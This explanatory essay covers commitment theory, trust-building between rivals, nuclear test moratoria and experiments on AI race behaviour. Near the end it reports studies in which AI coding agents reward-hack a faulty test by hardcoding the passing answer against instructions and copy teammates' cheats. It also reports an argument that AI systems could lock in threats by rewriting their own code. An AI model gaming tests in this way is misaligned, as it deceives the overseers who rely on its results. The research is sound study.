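Each actor can promise to match what the others do, without signing a common contract. Some shops, for example, promise to match any competitor's price. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) note in *A commitment folk theorem* that such promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. No seller can win customers by charging less, because the others' prices fall automatically.

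The same method can support restraint. Suppose the ten actors in the treaty example each name an amount of restraint, and all must provide the lowest amount named. Naming 10, the best common level, is then at least as good for each actor as naming anything else, whatever the others do. An actor that names less than the others lowers the amount everyone provides. The weakness is that the least willing actor determines how much restraint there is. If one actor valued restraint half as much as the others, it would name 5, and the payoff for each of the others would fall from 50 to 37.5.

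Conditional promises can also contradict each other or leave the outcome open. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices keeps both promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, no pair of moves keeps both promises if one player promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite. If both players promise to match, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises don't determine which happens.

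Kalai and colleagues avoid these circles by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. When both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate, even though the game is played only once.

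Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough set of commitments available, two players who meet only once can reach the same range of outcomes as patient players in a repeated game under the folk theorem. Each player remains free to make no commitment. The technique extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate.

Some of these outcomes require a fair lottery. In another of the paper's examples, two players each get 2 if both fight over something. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. They can average 5 each by agreeing to let chance decide who fights. They can hold the lottery without a referee if each submits a number between 0 and 1 and the part of the sum after the decimal point determines the winner. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the result.

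Like its counterpart for repeated games, the theorem allows many equilibria and doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Two players who can each choose from many contracts are bound only if they pick the same one. Kalai and colleagues think that non-binding talk beforehand would usually solve this problem.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make conditional commitments exact. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, players do not choose actions directly. Each submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses an action. Suppose both submit the following:

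*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a game played only once, without reputation or goodwill. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

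With more players, the shared program also contains a punishment for each of them. If player 3 submits a different program, the other players' programs choose the actions that minimize player 3's payoff. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, provided each gets at least as much as the punishment would leave them.

Comparing texts avoids an endless loop. If A's program ran B's program to predict its move, and B's program ran A's, both might run forever. But the comparison is fragile, because two programs that behave identically would treat each other as defectors if they differed by a single comma. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance, which is difficult for rivals.

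They also need to be sure that the program they read is the one that acts. A company can publish a rule for when it will pause, but its directors can override that rule. The idea fits somewhat better for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of companies, although access to an agent's code may not be enough. If the agent is a large neural network, a rival could have all its weights and still be unable to predict its decisions.

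Reading a rival's program could also reveal secrets, much as inspection does. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, who can commit to disclosing it only under certain conditions. In an AI race, a company's program might disclose the company's training records only if the rival's program was bound to do the same.

### What conditional promises require

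All these arrangements need a way to bind the parties, a way for them to see what others have promised or done, and an agreed definition of compliance.

| Arrangement | What makes it binding | What the parties must see | What they must agree on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing treaty | Enforcement, or a credible threat to abandon it | Who has joined and who is complying | Which actors count as everyone |
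| Club with penalties | Members' willingness to penalise outsiders | Who meets the club's standard | The standard and the size of the penalty |
| Refund bonus | A court, and a sponsor that can pay | Who has signed | The threshold, and what signers must do |
| Matching offer | A rule that prevents withdrawal | Each other's offers and conduct | How to measure restraint |
| Program equilibrium | A computer that carries out the programs' decisions | The programs themselves | The language and exact text |

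The hardest part of reaching an agreement in an AI race may be settling what counts as compliance. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other does. One takes this to mean starting no large training runs, while the other thinks it also rules out using AI to improve research methods. The first company could believe it had paused while the second saw a breach and kept racing. The later steps of Amodei's plan depend on other companies and governments, so they would also need terms that all parties understood the same way.

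### The danger of committing first

Whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences may rush to commit themselves before they have thought carefully. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and will usually give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits before its rivals can therefore control much of what they do, just as the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins a game of chicken.

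Moving "first" here depends on whether one agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. If neither driver in a game of Chicken learns of the other's commitment before making their own, both may throw away their steering wheels.

With the payoffs used earlier for chicken, the rush to commit can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can wait or rush to commit to defecting. If neither rushes, they cooperate and get 3 each. If only one rushes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both rush, then with probability x they commit without seeing each other's choice, and both get 0. Otherwise, each is equally likely to commit first and get 5 while the other gets 1, so each averages 3. Against a rival that rushes, a player therefore averages 3(1 − x) by rushing and gets 1 by waiting. As long as x is below two thirds, rushing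 is better for each player whatever the other does. At x = 0.5, both rush and average 1.5, half of what they would get if both waited.

Kokotajlo's main example shows that even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up at war. Two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands, but they use different well-known definitions of fairness. Suppose they must divide 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two shares, gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the total in proportion to the most each could get, gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to fighting for 67 and B for 50, they will fight.

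One objection is that an intelligent system would see such a disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the danger. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or fight destructive battles, so advanced AI systems may not either. He answers that an AI system might bind itself simply by altering its own code, while few people can change themselves this way, and that its victims might find it harder to retaliate. People also make devastating threats more often where no authority can stop them.

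A system foolish enough to accept this argument might also accept many other bad reasons to act in haste, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He is certain that the stakes justify more work on commitment races, but not that the races are a serious problem.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the title makes.

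Conditional promises avoid some of the danger because they can be compatible even when the parties make them at the same time. If both drivers in chicken commit to swerving for anyone who has made the same commitment, and to driving straight at anyone else, both swerve and each gets 3. But a driver who is sure to commit first, and sure that the other driver will see it in time, can still get 5 by throwing away the steering wheel.

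## How trust is built between rivals

Rivals that cannot make binding commitments may still both show restraint if they trust each other enough. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust in 2005 as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Trust can be expressed as the probability that an actor assigns to its rival having that preference. Trust concerns what the rival wants, and a rival that wants to cooperate may still defect out of fear.

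### How much trust cooperation needs

Take a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Suppose a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will defect, and let p be A's trust in B. As in the earlier stag hunt, A compares its expected payoffs, here 4p for cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ 2/3.

For any stag hunt, the threshold is

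(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Exposure, P − S, is what an actor loses by cooperating when its rival defects, so an actor with less exposure needs less trust to cooperate. Raising S from 0 to 1 halves exposure and lowers the required probability that the rival will cooperate from two thirds to one half. Raising S to 1.5 lowers it to one third.

Both sides have to pass the threshold, so A has a reason to reduce B's exposure as well as its own. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of American analysts who argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

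Low exposure also lets a state wait to see what its rival does. The dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was about how exposed the United States was. According to Jervis, opponents of the programme thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

A state that is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbours may make them less trusting, since it can exploit them. Jervis thought a state was in the best position when it would lose little if a rival cheated but a lot if cooperation collapsed.

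### Why precautions look like threats

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. When Germany built a large navy of its own, the British thought it was directed against them. They were partly right, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

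The dilemma is worse when leaders don't notice it. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that NATO's founding treaty was aimed only at aggression, and that any country that objected was like a guilty man who runs when nobody is chasing him. By this reasoning, an objection made out of fear counts as proof of bad intentions. A British army memo of 1903 compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither country would build.

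The opposite mistake is also dangerous. Jervis thought that Britain's leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War.

Two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous case, similar to Europe before 1914 | A milder dilemma, typical of most of history |
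| Attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression may still pay | The safest case |

A state that relies on forts and fixed guns shows that it is not planning an invasion, because neither can be used to invade. If attack and defence require different weapons, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor gives warning when it starts to arm, and everyone can agree to ban the weapons that are useful mainly for attack. But whether a weapon is offensive or defensive often depends on the situation. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

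Nuclear missiles on land can destroy a rival's missiles as well as its cities, so one side's build-up alarms the other. When Jervis wrote, missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and could not find the other side's submarines, so each side could build more of them without threatening the other's deterrent.

Much of what an AI company does to protect itself could also threaten its rivals. Chips bought for safety testing can also train a stronger model, and a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. A rival that sees only the purchase or the model's test scores learns little about the company's intentions.

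### Signals that an exploiter would not send

A trustworthy actor can try to prove itself with a costly signal, an act that an exploitative actor would be unwilling to fake. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that such reassurance can work if trustworthy actors are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Each player is either trustworthy or exploitative, and knows its own type but not the other's. Trustworthy players have the payoffs of a stag hunt, while exploitative players have those of a prisoner's dilemma. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a factor that represents the stakes.

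Suppose trustworthy players have the stag hunt payoffs above. For exploitative players, the top two payoffs are swapped, so exploiting a cooperator earns 4 and mutual cooperation earns 3. Each side's trust in the other is 50%, which is too low for trustworthy players to cooperate if they meet only once. In the second round, trustworthy players will cooperate only if the other player cooperated in the first. The table shows what each type expects to earn over both rounds, assuming the other player's first move reveals its type.

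| First-round stakes | Trustworthy: cooperate first | Trustworthy: defect first | Exploitative: cooperate first | Exploitative: defect first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 |

Cooperation in the first round separates trustworthy players from exploitative ones only when the stakes are between about 0.67 and 2. In that range, trustworthy players cooperate and exploitative ones defect. At stakes of 0.4, an exploitative player gains by cooperating first so that it can cheat in the second round, so cooperation is weak evidence of trustworthiness. At stakes of 3, even a trustworthy player won't risk cooperating.

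Such a range of stakes exists however low trust is, because both types lose the same amount if their rival exploits them, but only an exploitative player gives up a profit by cooperating with a cooperator. Kydd concluded that states that want only security can always find signals to reassure each other. But the range can be tiny. With these payoffs and trust of 10%, it runs from about 0.105 to 0.118, and rivals that hardly trust each other are unlikely to judge the stakes that precisely. Mutual defection in both rounds also remains an equilibrium whatever the stakes are.

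Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, by paying each one according to an assigned type. As predicted, costlier signals were more informative. Trustworthy players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were also most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes, but even then they did so only slightly more than 40% of the time. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, the highest rate was still only 54%.

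Low initial trust did more harm than Kydd expected, partly because some players were too pessimistic. Among trustworthy players who would have benefited from cooperating first, those who defected were right 65% of the time when they later guessed their partner's type, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Experienced leaders may be better judges than students, but they also have more to lose.

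A company's signal of trustworthiness is more credible the more an exploitative company would give up by sending it. Anthropic's delay of its next training run could be such a signal, but if any company would have needed the delay for technical reasons, it would reveal nothing about Anthropic's motives. Even a convincing signal shows only what a company's current leaders want, and Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors.

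### Building trust in small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start from almost no trust. In October 1961 he spoke at Harvard to Tocsin, a student group concerned with disarmament. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported that he saw hope in the arms race because each side had become used to answering the other's moves, and a side that matched threats might also match concessions.

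His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works as follows:

1. One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing.
2. It carries out the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and in a way the rival can check.
3. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If not, the initiator can try other small steps for a while.
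4. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator resists and goes no further. It keeps enough weapons to retaliate throughout.

The loss from betrayal is therefore limited to the latest step. If the steps put 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units at risk, and the rival matches the first three but exploits the fourth, the initiator loses 8. A single offer of 15 would have put all 15 at risk. Osgood's announcements also make a response easier to recognise, since the rival knows which step it is answering.

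A patient rival could match the small steps to exploit a large one. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied this problem in a partnership where the two sides jointly set the stakes and each can cooperate or betray the other. If the stakes begin low, partners who were always going to cheat may do so before there is much to lose. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson showed that starting with low stakes makes cooperation between good partners possible however pessimistic they are at first. As an example, he noted in a summary of his research project that countries usually make arms treaties in phases.

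The stakes must not rise too quickly. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use a model in which a cheat's gain is proportional to the stakes. Suppose that at stakes of 1 a cheat earns 1 per round by cooperating or 20 once by betraying, which ends the relationship. The discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating forever at those stakes is worth only 10, so the cheat will betray eventually. It prefers betraying now to waiting one more round if

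20 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 20g,

where g is the ratio of the next round's stakes to this round's. The stakes can therefore rise by at most 5.6% per round. At that pace, going from 1% of the full stakes to 100% takes about 85 rounds.

If each round lasted a month, the rounds would take seven years, much longer than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model of three AI companies. These numbers are only illustrative, but a fast race may not allow enough time to build trust this way. For the method to work, partners must also be able to divide the stakes. If the last step gives one of them the chance to win permanently, a partner who plans to cheat has a reason to behave well until then.

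People seem to see the appeal of starting with small stakes. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let players divide the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma between two rounds, and the players used a smaller first round to achieve cooperation.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing, but in August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year while the three countries negotiated a ban. Although the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, all three had stopped by November. Eisenhower had seen the public-relations value of a moratorium as early as 1954, when he told advisers that it could put the Russians "on the spot", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research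 institute in Washington.

The United States risked falling behind in weapons design. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing in 1961 for this reason. Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but not every small one underground. On-site inspection might have helped, but the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver.

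On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large new series of nuclear tests, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of official records, the CIA's Herbert Scoville estimated that the Soviets had probably begun preparing the test sites that spring and had continued design work since 1958. American officials were especially worried that even a treaty would not prevent such preparations.

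The moratorium was therefore a poor example of starting small. Each month without tests looked like more evidence of good faith, but the longer the pause lasted, the more a side that was secretly preparing could gain by suddenly ending it. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if companies could keep improving their methods and stockpiling chips. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) begins its history of the later treaty with this period. The moratorium therefore has a place in the negotiations, but its abrupt end is unlikely to have increased trust.

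### Kennedy's announcement in June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced new test-ban talks in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within weeks the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning tests everywhere except underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it took effect in October.

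Kennedy risked little by promising not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States had completed a long series of atmospheric tests the previous year, could continue testing underground, and could withdraw the promise if anyone else tested. Other countries could check compliance fairly easily, because an atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that they can collect.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that the "Kennedy experiment" had worked much as gradualists such as Osgood predicted, with each side answering the other's gestures. But Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan had already offered to give up atmospheric tests in September 1961, and the Soviet Union had refused. By 1963 it had finished its own tests, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and its quarrel with China had deepened. Many historians give these changes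 much of the credit. A government intent on exploiting its rival could have made Kennedy's promise just as easily, so the speech probably did more to show that an agreement was possible than to prove American intentions.

The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint over possible breaches of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Underground explosions sometimes released radioactivity, and American officials thought Soviet leaks broke the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both sides public criticism. This restraint kept accidental leaks from ending the treaty, as they could have if each side had retaliated automatically.

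### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration refused to join. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States conducted more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

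Gorbachev gave up nearly 19 months of testing while his rival continued, a greater sacrifice than Kennedy's. The halt was also unusually visible, because in 1986 the Soviet Union allowed American scientists working with a private environmental group to set up earthquake detectors near its main test site.

The moratorium failed to obtain a matching halt. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has nevertheless credited the scientists behind it with making intrusive monitoring more acceptable in Moscow. In his 2005 book, Kydd attributes the growth of Western trust mainly to larger concessions that followed. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw assault and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. An exploitative state would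 have wanted to keep those units because they would have been the most useful in an attack.

Osgood recommended patience when a rival does not respond to the first steps, and Gorbachev was patient. But the West began to trust him only after he moved on to steps that would have required great sacrifice to fake.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975 without an inspection system.

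The United States thought it was risking little by giving up biological weapons. Its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, and Nixon's advisers doubted that germ weapons had much military use. A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union could see the United States closing or converting its facilities, but could not rule out secret work elsewhere.

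The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

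Historians such as Jonathan Tucker credit Nixon's decision with opening the way to the treaty. The decision did not convince the Soviet leadership, some of whom apparently believed the United States was continuing its weapons program in secret. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American disinformation about secret weapons research encouraged this belief. The decision was also weak evidence of American intentions because the United States hardly valued the weapons it gave up.

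The Soviet signature was even weaker evidence of good faith, because a state that planned to cheat could sign a treaty without inspections and give up almost nothing. The United States could safely go first because it had little to lose if the Soviets cheated. But that low exposure did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk, and it would not protect anyone from a rival's secret AI project that caused a disaster on its own.

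## Experiments with people and with AI models

Historical cases such as the nuclear test moratoria each happened once and had many causes. An experiment can put hundreds of players in the same situation and change one condition at a time, although the situation is artificial and the players have little at stake.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, of whom 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice, and then saw what both had chosen and how far each had got. The rules were as follows:

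- Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe by 1.5.
- In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average.
- The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
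- A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A player who lost the race ran no risk.

The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Risk ceiling | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
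| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a ceiling of 10%, there is no dilemma, because both players earn slightly more if both are always Unsafe. At the higher ceilings, the game in the table is a stag hunt. When the ceiling is 60%, a player should be Safe if at least 68% sure that the rival will be too, but when it is 90%, being 3% sure is enough.

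Participants took far more risks than that. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% ceiling and 56% of the time at both higher ceilings. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for risky gambles would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% ceiling later, and participants chose Unsafe more often there than at the other two, by a statistically significant but modest margin.

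Players may take these risks partly because they can win without being Unsafe in every round. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% ceiling, that round creates only a 10% risk of a setback.

### Falling behind and copying the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's previous choice, so in this respect the players' choices behaved like strategic complements. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 70%. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

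The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move a probability of 50% to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of a player's position is hard to isolate, partly because choosing Unsafe helps put a player ahead.

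Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one. It did not assign the rival's moves at random either, so it is hard to tell who was influencing whom.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population whose members use one of four strategies and tend to copy those who earn more. Two of the strategies are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When earnings strongly determine whom members copy, always playing Unsafe does best at the 10% ceiling, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90%. Against an Unsafe rival, starting Safe and then copying leaves a player half a step behind and not exposed to the setback.

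This version of the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2%, far from the observed rates. The model comes closer only if people pay little attention to earnings when choosing whom to copy and often switch strategy at random. It therefore illustrates how risky play can persist among people who copy each other, but its fit to the data is weak evidence that this happened.

### Language models in the same race

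In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Five were small or fast models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, while people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

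The models also responded to the risk ceiling in different ways. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe over whole races. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

| Player | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
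| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was even more extreme, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests it also chose Safe at the middle ceiling. This is close to the policy that earns the pair the most when the model plays a copy of itself.

Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the players' first five rounds into groups with similar sequences of moves. It found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly Safe groups, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two groups that began with both players choosing Safe. Some of this difference is expected, because the human sample contained 340 individuals and each model is a single system that the researchers ran many times.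 Taken together, the seven models varied a great deal.

Averages can mislead when comparing models with people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of people's next choices, was a weak predictor of the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, yet the rival's last move was the best predictor of its choices too.

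Instructions could also change the models' behaviour greatly. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive was keen on risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let an AI agent make such decisions could therefore get almost any level of caution by choosing the model and the prompt.

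The models may not have understood the game, either. When Pham and colleagues tested a separate, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether those models made the same mistakes.

Races with three, four and five players used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither pattern supports a simple rule that more competitors mean more risk. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the number of players.

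A player's position can also be misleading in these races. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because the copies that had already taken more risks were in front, the same difficulty as in the human experiment.

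### Copying a teammate's cheat

Unsafe conduct can also spread among agents that are not competing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by, for example, writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

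Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models did the same to varying degrees, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

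Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% copied it even when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. The timing of warnings from honest teammates also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

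Vaid also placed one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem. When agents instead went straight on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

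This is imitation rather than strategic defection. A company that speeds up because its rival has is responding to a change in what it stands to gain or lose. An agent in Vaid's experiments lost nothing when a teammate cheated, and it still had to pass the same test. Vaid suggests that the agent took the example as permission, or learned from it a method that worked. Agents may also have inferred from the label "accepted" that cheating would succeed, but that cannot explain why so many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

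Strategic defection and imitation call for different remedies. Lower rewards for winning, or protection for a company that holds back, should reduce strategic defection but would do little about imitation, which depends on what agents see others do and get away with. Hiding cheating from other agents might stop them from imitating it, but hiding a rival's defection would prevent the retaliation that deters defection.

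In any single round of the race experiment, Unsafe earned 1.4 more than Safe whatever the rival did, so the rival's previous move did not change the immediate gain from choosing Unsafe. Participants who followed a rival into Unsafe may have been trying to keep up or retaliate, but some may just have taken the rival's move as a sign of how people play the game.

### Do followers match a leader?

Experiments on cooperation suggest that many people will match someone who cooperates first, but often not fully, and less often when matching is expensive.

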